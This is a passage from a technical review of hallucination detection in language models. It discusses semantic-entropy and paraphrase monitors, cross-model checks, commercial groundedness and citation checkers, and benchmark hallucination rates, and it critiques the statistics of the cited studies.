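Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 15 extra answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They then tested monitors separately on these repeated errors and on unstable ones, using equal numbers of each. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

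| Monitor | Repeated errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors with the same test of meaning that semantic entropy uses. The other rows are more informative because they cover monitors that don't count disagreement but still do worse on repeated errors.

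Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Unstable errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues in newer models, disagreement will reveal a shrinking share of their errors.

### Asking the same thing in other words

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model repeats, but rephrasing it might. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They asked each one again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for randomness. To make sure that the paraphrases gave no hints, they checked that these made the right answer no more probable, on average, than the original question did.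 They then sorted the questions into three classes:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, stated without doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know".

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. They use "confabulation" differently from the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, where the word meant an error that changes from one attempt to the next, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

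The classes don't correspond to repeated and unstable errors. A model might always answer "Edinburgh" when asked where Pallow studied, but "Glasgow" when asked which university Pallow attended. This is a semantic illusion, even though repeating the first question would always produce the same answer. A model that names a different wrong university each time is still confabulating.

A semantic illusion is also weak evidence that the model knows the answer. A model that guesses correctly on 5% of phrasings has a 40% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in thirty. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit, because the model might answer correctly on a further paraphrase. The labels were still fairly stable, and those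 based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (kappa of about 0.8).

### What the monitors flagged

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which detect errors through some form of uncertainty. Only two of the seven, SelfCheckGPT and a method that looks for self-contradictions, work from text alone. The table gives averages over all seven. The researchers classified the questions twice, once with instructions that asked only for an answer and once with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know".

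| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Mean risk score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the monitors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **"I don't know" invited** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean risk score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the monitors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

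Expressed uncertainty has the highest mean risk score under both sets of instructions. Kim and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty, which they don't consider hallucination.

That conclusion goes too far, because the label describes the question rather than the answer the monitor saw. A question goes in the uncertainty class if the model replies "I don't know" to any version of it, but the monitors received only the original version. When the instructions invited that reply, the class grew from 2% to 32% of wrong answers, and almost all of the added questions had previously been classed as confabulations. Under the answer-only instructions, the model had answered those same questions wrongly and without any sign of doubt. If the monitors judged the same answers both times, as the paper's description implies, most of the "expressed uncertainty"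 they flagged consisted of confident errors, which a monitor should flag. The finding would then be that monitors do better on errors where the model would admit ignorance if invited to.

The finding that monitors miss half of all confabulations covers only the 4% of wrong answers on which the model never admitted doubt, even when invited to. With answer-only instructions, the seven monitors missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rates.

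Correction methods differ more clearly. Those that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the others corrected almost none.

### How to count "I don't know"

Counting refusals as hallucinations can inflate a monitor's AUROC. Suppose a test has 60 correct answers, 20 confident errors and 20 refusals. The monitor gives every refusal a higher hallucination score than every correct answer, but it can't distinguish confident errors from correct answers, so its AUROC on confident errors is 0.50. If the tester counts refusals as hallucinations, the AUROC rises to 0.75, the average of 1.00 for refusals and 0.50 for confident errors, even though the monitor detects false statements no better than chance.

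Counting refusals as hallucinations will raise the measured accuracy of a monitor based on hedging or the model's stated confidence, but it will lower that of a monitor based on disagreement between answers if the model refuses every time. This may have happened with the SQuAD refusals that Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. Consider the reply "I'm not sure, but maybe Edinburgh":

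| Labelling rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Expressed uncertainty, so not a hallucination |
| Tan and colleagues | Incorrect, because hedging doesn't excuse a false statement |
| *The Labeling Problem* | Hallucination, because it contains a specific false detail |

The last rule comes from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which otherwise treats vague or non-committal answers as incorrect but not hallucinated. Tan and colleagues remove plain refusals from their test.

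Researchers disagree about the definition that Kim and colleagues favour. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from the source, and 4% as an inconsistency within a response. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, and 23 (95.8%) thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four (16.7%) had done so in their own work.

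The survey gives more support for reporting the classes separately than for leaving one out. The answer "maybe Edinburgh" still points readers to the wrong city, even if "maybe" encourages them to check.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They placed each question in a longer prompt and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In one prompt, a child asked for help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test.

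For each model, the researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the main results, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above that threshold. The researchers found these high-certainty errors whether they measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, or by semantic entropy.

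Any imperfect monitor will miss some errors, so that result could be noise. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the two prompts produced confident errors on the same questions. They did so more often than chance would predict, so the errors are partly systematic. With Llama on TriviaQA and certainty measured by probability, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 4% for same-sized random sets of errors. With semantic entropy, the figures were 17% and 3%.

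The Alice and Bob prompt is flawed because it describes Alice as the smarter student and tells the model that Bob only needs to pass, so a model that answers as Bob may be playing a mediocre student. The child's prompt has no such cue but also produced confident errors.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make high-certainty errors more common. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. When Simhi and colleagues tried to filter out errors by certainty, the measure based on varied samples left the most errors in place. That measure was also the closest to what a text-only user could run.

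All these errors would be semantic illusions under Kim and colleagues' definition, because the model answers the plain question correctly. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies errors separately by the model's knowledge and its certainty. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors where a model settles on a false association from errors caused by unstable reasoning. Disagreement is suited to detecting the unstable kind. No family of monitors performed best on all of that paper's benchmarks.

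### Rephrasing as a monitor

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects errors by rephrasing the question. The model writes ten versions, checks that they mean the same thing and answers each one. The risk score is the share of those answers that conflict with the original answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered three times that 3691 is not prime, but correctly called it prime when asked three rephrased versions of the question.

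A fuller version also asks a second model the questions. The table gives AUROC with GPT-3.5 as the model under test and Guanaco-33B, an open model, as the second.

| Questions | Same question repeated | Rephrased questions | Second model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – | – |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
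| NQ-open | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

The prime-number test is very easy to pass, so the rise from 0.659 to 0.994 doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. All 500 numbers are prime, so the correct answer is always "Yes", and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves, all of them "No". A program that flagged every "No" would score 1.00. The monitor could succeed merely because GPT-3.5 tends to say "Yes" to the rephrased questions, whatever the number. Including numbers that aren't prime would have tested for this. The senator questions have the same flaw, except that the correct answer is always "No".

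HotpotQA and NQ-open provide better evidence because their answers vary and people labelled them. Rephrasing raised AUROC by 0.07 on both, and by 0.05 to 0.08 when the tested model was GPT-4 or PaLM 2. These gains are useful, but each set had only about 250 examples.

The second model helped on HotpotQA but not on NQ-open. In another test containing only false answers about senators, rephrasing alone caught 97% of them. The check with Guanaco caught 46%, and the one with the smaller Falcon-7B caught 21%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the second models' frequent refusals to answer.

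### When to consult another model

*Verify when Uncertain* gives a reason to look beyond the model's own answers. The researchers trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate how well hallucinations could be detected, at best, from the agreement among ten answers. The best existing scores were already close to this estimated limit. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

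To save money, their monitor accepts answers with low disagreement, flags those with high disagreement, and consults the second model only about the rest. Like searching only when answers disagree, this rule misses repeated errors, where consulting the second model would help most.

The savings were also modest, at up to 28%. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10 on the three question sets. A developer who worries mainly about repeated errors could send the consistent answers to the second model too, but would then have to check many correct ones.

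The choice of second model matters a lot. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Mistral-7B, which answered 66% of questions correctly, checked OLMo-7B, which answered 39% correctly. The better of two signals from Mistral detected OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own entropy. When Llama-3-8B (67% correct) checked Qwen-7B (59%), the better signal had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own entropy. A second model that is only slightly more accurate may therefore detect errors less well than the first model's own uncertainty does.

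### When both models are wrong

If both models have learned the same mistake, they agree and the monitor accepts the answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Comparing the two models could in principle expose the other 90% or so of Qwen's repeated errors, though it would also raise false alarms when Qwen was right and Llama was wrong.

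*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. On two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

The two studies measure different things. Suppose model A makes 100 errors, model B is also wrong on 20 of those questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 10. The models agree on 10% of A's errors but on 50% of the questions both get wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, which makes agreement more likely.

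Comparing answers from several models can still miss repeated errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option out of nine. A vote among the models would have accepted that option all seven times, though the answer key could be wrong on some of these questions.

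Tan and colleagues gave a model's answer to the second model as text and trained a probe on the second model's internal states, rather than using its answers. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen itself. The Llama probe may have done better because Llama, a much larger model, knew more of the facts. Developers could use this method on a closed model because they need internal access only to the second one, but they would need labelled answers to train the probe.

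### A theorem about detection

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked when automatic detection is possible in principle. They make these assumptions:

- There is a countable list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of them, K, is the real world.
- The detector sees the true statements of K one at a time. Each appears eventually, but nobody shows the detector a statement labelled false.
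- The detector can check whether a statement is true in any listed world, and whether it belongs to G, the set of everything the language model can output.
- There are no prompts, and no limits on time or computation.

After each statement, the detector guesses whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if some program could work out which world is real from the same stream of statements. A program that has identified the real world, K, can detect hallucinations by checking the model's outputs against it. To prove the converse, they give the detector each possible world as if it were the model's output. They discard worlds that lack a statement already seen, and the detector rules out worlds that contain statements not in K. Eventually, the first world left on the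 list is K. Dana Angluin had already shown that identifying the real world is possible only for a very limited range of lists.

Suppose the true statements are either all the positive whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model outputs every positive whole number. The detector first sees the number 1, over and over, as an example of a true statement. The limit might be 1, so the detector must eventually flag the model as hallucinating. It then sees 2 until it flags the model again, then 3, and so on forever. Every number turns out to be true, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector flagged it infinitely often.

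The paper wrongly claims that no detector can work in its example, where the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. The smallest number in the stream eventually identifies the world (2 for the even numbers), and the detector can then check the model's outputs. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable list when the detector receives labelled false statements as well as true ones. The detector flags the model as hallucinating as soon as it finds a statement labelled false in G. Because every false statement eventually arrives with its label, the detector never has to generalize from examples. The proof supports using false examples in training, but doesn't establish how many a real monitor needs.

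The impossibility result also depends on the true statements of one world being able to contain all those of another. If, for every statement, each world included either the statement or its denial, this couldn't happen. True statements alone would then be enough for detection, because a true denial such as "Pallow did not study at Edinburgh" gives the same information as "Pallow studied at Edinburgh" labelled false.

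Neither result limits the AUROC of a practical monitor. The theorem concerns a verdict on the whole model, which a single false output decides, whereas users need to know whether a particular answer is false. It also requires the detector to become permanently right, while a monitor can be useful with an AUROC of 0.8. Finally, G is a set, so it doesn't include how often the model gives each answer. A falsehood the model repeats every time and one it produces once in a thousand attempts are the same in the theorem, so the theorem can't show how much a monitor could learn from disagreement.

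## Evidence from monitors and models in use

Companies already sell hallucination monitors, and some academic conferences use them to screen submissions. Most published accuracy figures still come from tests on prepared datasets, and the company reporting them often has a product in the test. There are almost no figures for how many true and false flags a monitor raises on a company's ordinary traffic.

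### Document checkers offered as products

Many commercial monitors are document checkers, which compare an answer with the documents an assistant retrieved before writing it. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven checkers on 6,500 examples, about half of them labelled hallucinated. The researchers work for Quotient AI, whose own product ranked first. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

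| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Lynx 8B (Patronus AI) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Azure Groundedness (Microsoft) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
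| Vertex AI Grounding (Google) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Quotient leads MiniCheck and Lynx by 1.3 points, or about 85 examples. The false-alarm rates matter more to a buyer. If 5% of answers were unfaithful instead of half, Quotient's precision would fall from 0.76 to 0.14, and Azure's from 0.78 to 0.16. Azure's figures may overstate its performance, because Emery and colleagues couldn't get results from it for 304 of the longest examples.

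Many of the errors in HalluMix did not come from a language model. Emery and colleagues created some by pairing a summary with an unrelated document, and these should be easy to catch. They also added ten irrelevant passages to each faithful example, to imitate a poor search, but none to the hallucinated ones. A program could therefore recognize faithful examples by detecting irrelevant passages, without checking anything else. For a checker that hasn't learned this pattern, the added passages only make faithful examples harder to confirm, so false-alarm rates on HalluMix may be higher than they would be in a system with good search.

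The ranking also changes with text length. On summaries of government reports, Lynx had an accuracy of 0.94, Quotient 0.60 and MiniCheck 0.51. Quotient and MiniCheck check one sentence at a time and flag the whole answer if any sentence fails, so false alarms accumulate in long summaries.

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025) tested five monitors on six datasets of answers written from supplied documents, several of them financial or medical. The study appeared on the blog of Cleanlab, which makes one of the five monitors, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM combines a model's own assessment of the answer with agreement among repeated answers and other measures of probability. It was one of the two best monitors by AUROC on all six datasets. A plain LLM judge running on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, was in the top two on three of them.

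Four of the six datasets came from HaluBench, whose developers had deliberately introduced errors by altering answers. Sardana and Mueller dropped the rest of HaluBench after finding many labelling errors. They also left out Lynx's results on four datasets because Lynx had been trained on them. One of these was PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions also used in HalluMix. Lynx scored 0.93 on the PubMedQA portion of HalluMix, while no other checker exceeded 0.67, so its training probably explains part of that lead.

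Errors that models make naturally are harder to catch than errors produced on purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested five monitors on HaluEval, which contains deliberately produced errors, and on datasets of natural errors in answers based on documents. Every monitor's F1 was above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the natural errors. Differences in the base rate of errors could explain some of the gap.

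### FaithBench and cases chosen for disagreement

Vectara, the maker of HHEM, also created FaithBench, a set of summaries in which people marked the hallucinations. Existing monitors scored only about 50% on it. According to Vectara's follow-up paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench has 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. Vectara picked articles on which hallucination detectors had often disagreed.

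That choice pushes accuracy towards 50%. When two monitors give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those cases is 50% however good they are. If each is right on 90% of all summaries and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the summaries, and each is right on half of those. Vectara used several detectors and selected whole articles rather than single summaries, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. FaithBench can show which hard cases a monitor gets wrong, but not how accurate the monitor is on everyday summaries.

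In the follow-up paper, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench using FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge examples of hallucinations marked by people. Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.8% with the same method. Selecting the articles pulled the scores of the monitors used in the selection towards 50%. It didn't affect other monitors in the same way, so part of their lead comes from the selection.

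### What a citation checker verifies

An invented reference should be easier to catch than most false claims, because a real publication usually leaves a record. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, offers a tool for this called Hallucination Check. According to Shmatko and Esau's *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, the tool splits each citation into parts and searches GPTZero's own database, bibliographic services and the web. It then compares the title, authors, publisher, date, URL and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) with the best matches. It uses fixed rules to reach a verdict, and labels a citation "fake" if the title or the authors are wrong.

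These steps establish whether a source exists as cited, but not whether it supports the claim. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines both questions for an October 2025 KPMG report on customer service and AI agents. Investigators found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, while 28 had paraphrased titles or false details and 12 were too vague to trace. An expert at GPTZero then judged by hand whether the likely source of each traceable citation supported the claim. The table combines the two sets of verdicts.

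| Does the cited source exist? | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated citation (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones led to a page that did. This small sample shows no sign that a correct citation made a claim more reliable. The investigators accepted one citation of an article on the bank UBS, although the article didn't describe the AI agents that KPMG had cited it for.

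*KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), a June entry in the OECD's incident database, repeats GPTZero's count in a summary marked as AI-generated. The accounting news site Going Concern, which describes the KPMG report as "now removed", also relies on GPTZero's findings, so neither source is an independent check of the 45 verdicts.

### Misses and false alarms in citation checks

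Goldman reported in January 2026 that GPTZero had found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers and released 100 confirmed cases from 53 of them.

A list of confirmed cases can't show how often GPTZero's tool flags genuine citations or misses invented ones, because it leaves out both kinds of error. *Hallucination Detector* used the 100 cases to test another checker, AtomGPT, and acknowledges that this measures recall but not precision. The measured recall may be too high, because the cases include only invented citations that GPTZero's tool had already caught.

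GPTZero's own figures differ. The KPMG investigation gives a catch rate of 99 in 100 flawed citations and describes the false-positive rate only as "higher". Shmatko and Esau tested the tool on 98 difficult citations, 52 of which were fake, and report a recall of 94.2% and a precision of 96.1%. They also ran it on 419 genuine citations from published papers, and it flagged two as fake, a rate of 0.5% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%). It failed to give a clean match for 30 of the 419, so a reviewer who treated every such result as suspicious would have a false-alarm rate of 7%.

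In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested their own checker, CiteTracer, on 957 fabricated citations from papers that two conferences had rejected because of such citations. It caught 97.1%. This is better evidence than most because the conference organizers, rather than the developers, supplied the labels. However, 807 of the citations came from ICLR, a conference that, according to Shmatko and Esau, uses GPTZero's tool in its reviews. If the tool helped select the cases, fabrications that are hard for software to find may be missing. Because all 957 citations were fabricated, any evidence on false alarms has to come from two other sets, of 2,450 and 1,000 citations. The developers built these from real references and altered details in many of them.

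The most informative audit, an automated check of 50 survey papers about language models, reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of their citations were "phantoms". İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, retracted that figure in November after rechecking the papers. The original program had read citations from PDF files, picking up extra text after valid identifiers and extracting nothing from 16 of the papers. İlter could match 731 of its 939 phantoms to entries in the papers' source files, and none of those was fabricated.

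The new audit worked directly from the source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Its automatic first pass marked 49 references as likely fabrications, but only five of them were. Recall was therefore 38%, and precision was 10% even though the pass wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of genuine references. The pass classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because they closely resembled real works. One combined the correct identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, with invented authors and a longer title, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm it. The audit found all 13 by reviewing 326 references with help from the AI model Claude, and it would have missed any fabrication among the 8,645 that passed automatically.

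If GPTZero's tool matched its published recall of 94.2% and false-alarm rate of 0.5% on papers like these, only about 22% of its "fake" verdicts would be right. At a base rate of 1%, about two-thirds would be right. A reviewer can improve on this by looking at whole papers, because fabrications cluster. Of the 13 that İlter found, 11 were in two papers.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors if they only want to know how common invented citations are. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a method that measures how often references have titles that match nothing in the major databases, then compares that rate with the rate from before language models came into use. This gave an estimate of about 147,000 hallucinated citations in four collections of papers in 2025. The comparison corrects for database gaps that stay constant over time, but it can't identify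 which references are invented.

### How often current models fabricate

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of this variation comes from what testers count as a hallucination and which questions they ask.

AA-Omniscience, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as

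wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer, not how often its answers are wrong. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. It is a very small model that presumably declines most questions it can't answer correctly.

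Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. By the formula above, its hallucination rate would be roughly 12/21, or 57%, but the 12% is closer to the base rate a monitor would face. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

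*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which models answered questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, then two follow-ups, and had to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, a claim counted as hallucinated if the cited source didn't exist as described or didn't support the claim's details. For programming, the whole response counted as hallucinated if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

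| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | not tested |

Search mainly reduced faulty references. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of the model's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. A tool that checked only whether the cited sources exist would miss most of these errors.

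The labels came from an automatic judge that searches the web and reads full documents, including PDFs. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which reads only search snippets. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge's errors could shift the hallucination rates by several points, but they can't explain the gap between HalluHard and easier tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models hallucinate on about 1% of claims in LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented subjects, even without web search.

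### What those rates mean for a monitor

The table applies the precision formula to these rates. The first monitor has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The second has the recall and false-alarm rate that Quotient's checker had in HalluMix.

| Test and model | Share fabricated | Precision, first monitor | Precision, second monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-5 models | about 1% | 7% | 3% |
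| AA-Omniscience, best Gemini 4 models | at most 4% | at most 25% | at most 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 | about 12% | 52% | 30% |
| HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| HalluHard, Opus 4.5 without search | 60% | 92% | 83% |

The same monitor's flags could thus be wrong more than 90% of the time on easy subjects and right 90% of the time on obscure ones. These figures are only illustrative, because recall and the false-alarm rate would also change with the task. The tests also don't sample what people ordinarily ask, since AA-Omniscience drops easy questions and HalluHard deliberately includes obscure material. To measure a monitor's precision on their own product, developers have to label a sample of the product's answers.

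Most studies of monitors also use much older models. Li and colleagues published OpenHalDet in June 2026, but one of its main models, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from July 2024, more than two years before Claude Fable 5.2. The responses in RAGTruth come from models from 2023, and even HalluHard's newest models are about a year old. Sardana and Mueller warn that checkers trained on the errors of particular models may do worse when later models make different errors. Their employer has a commercial interest in this warning because its product can run on any model, but the published tests provide little evidence against it.
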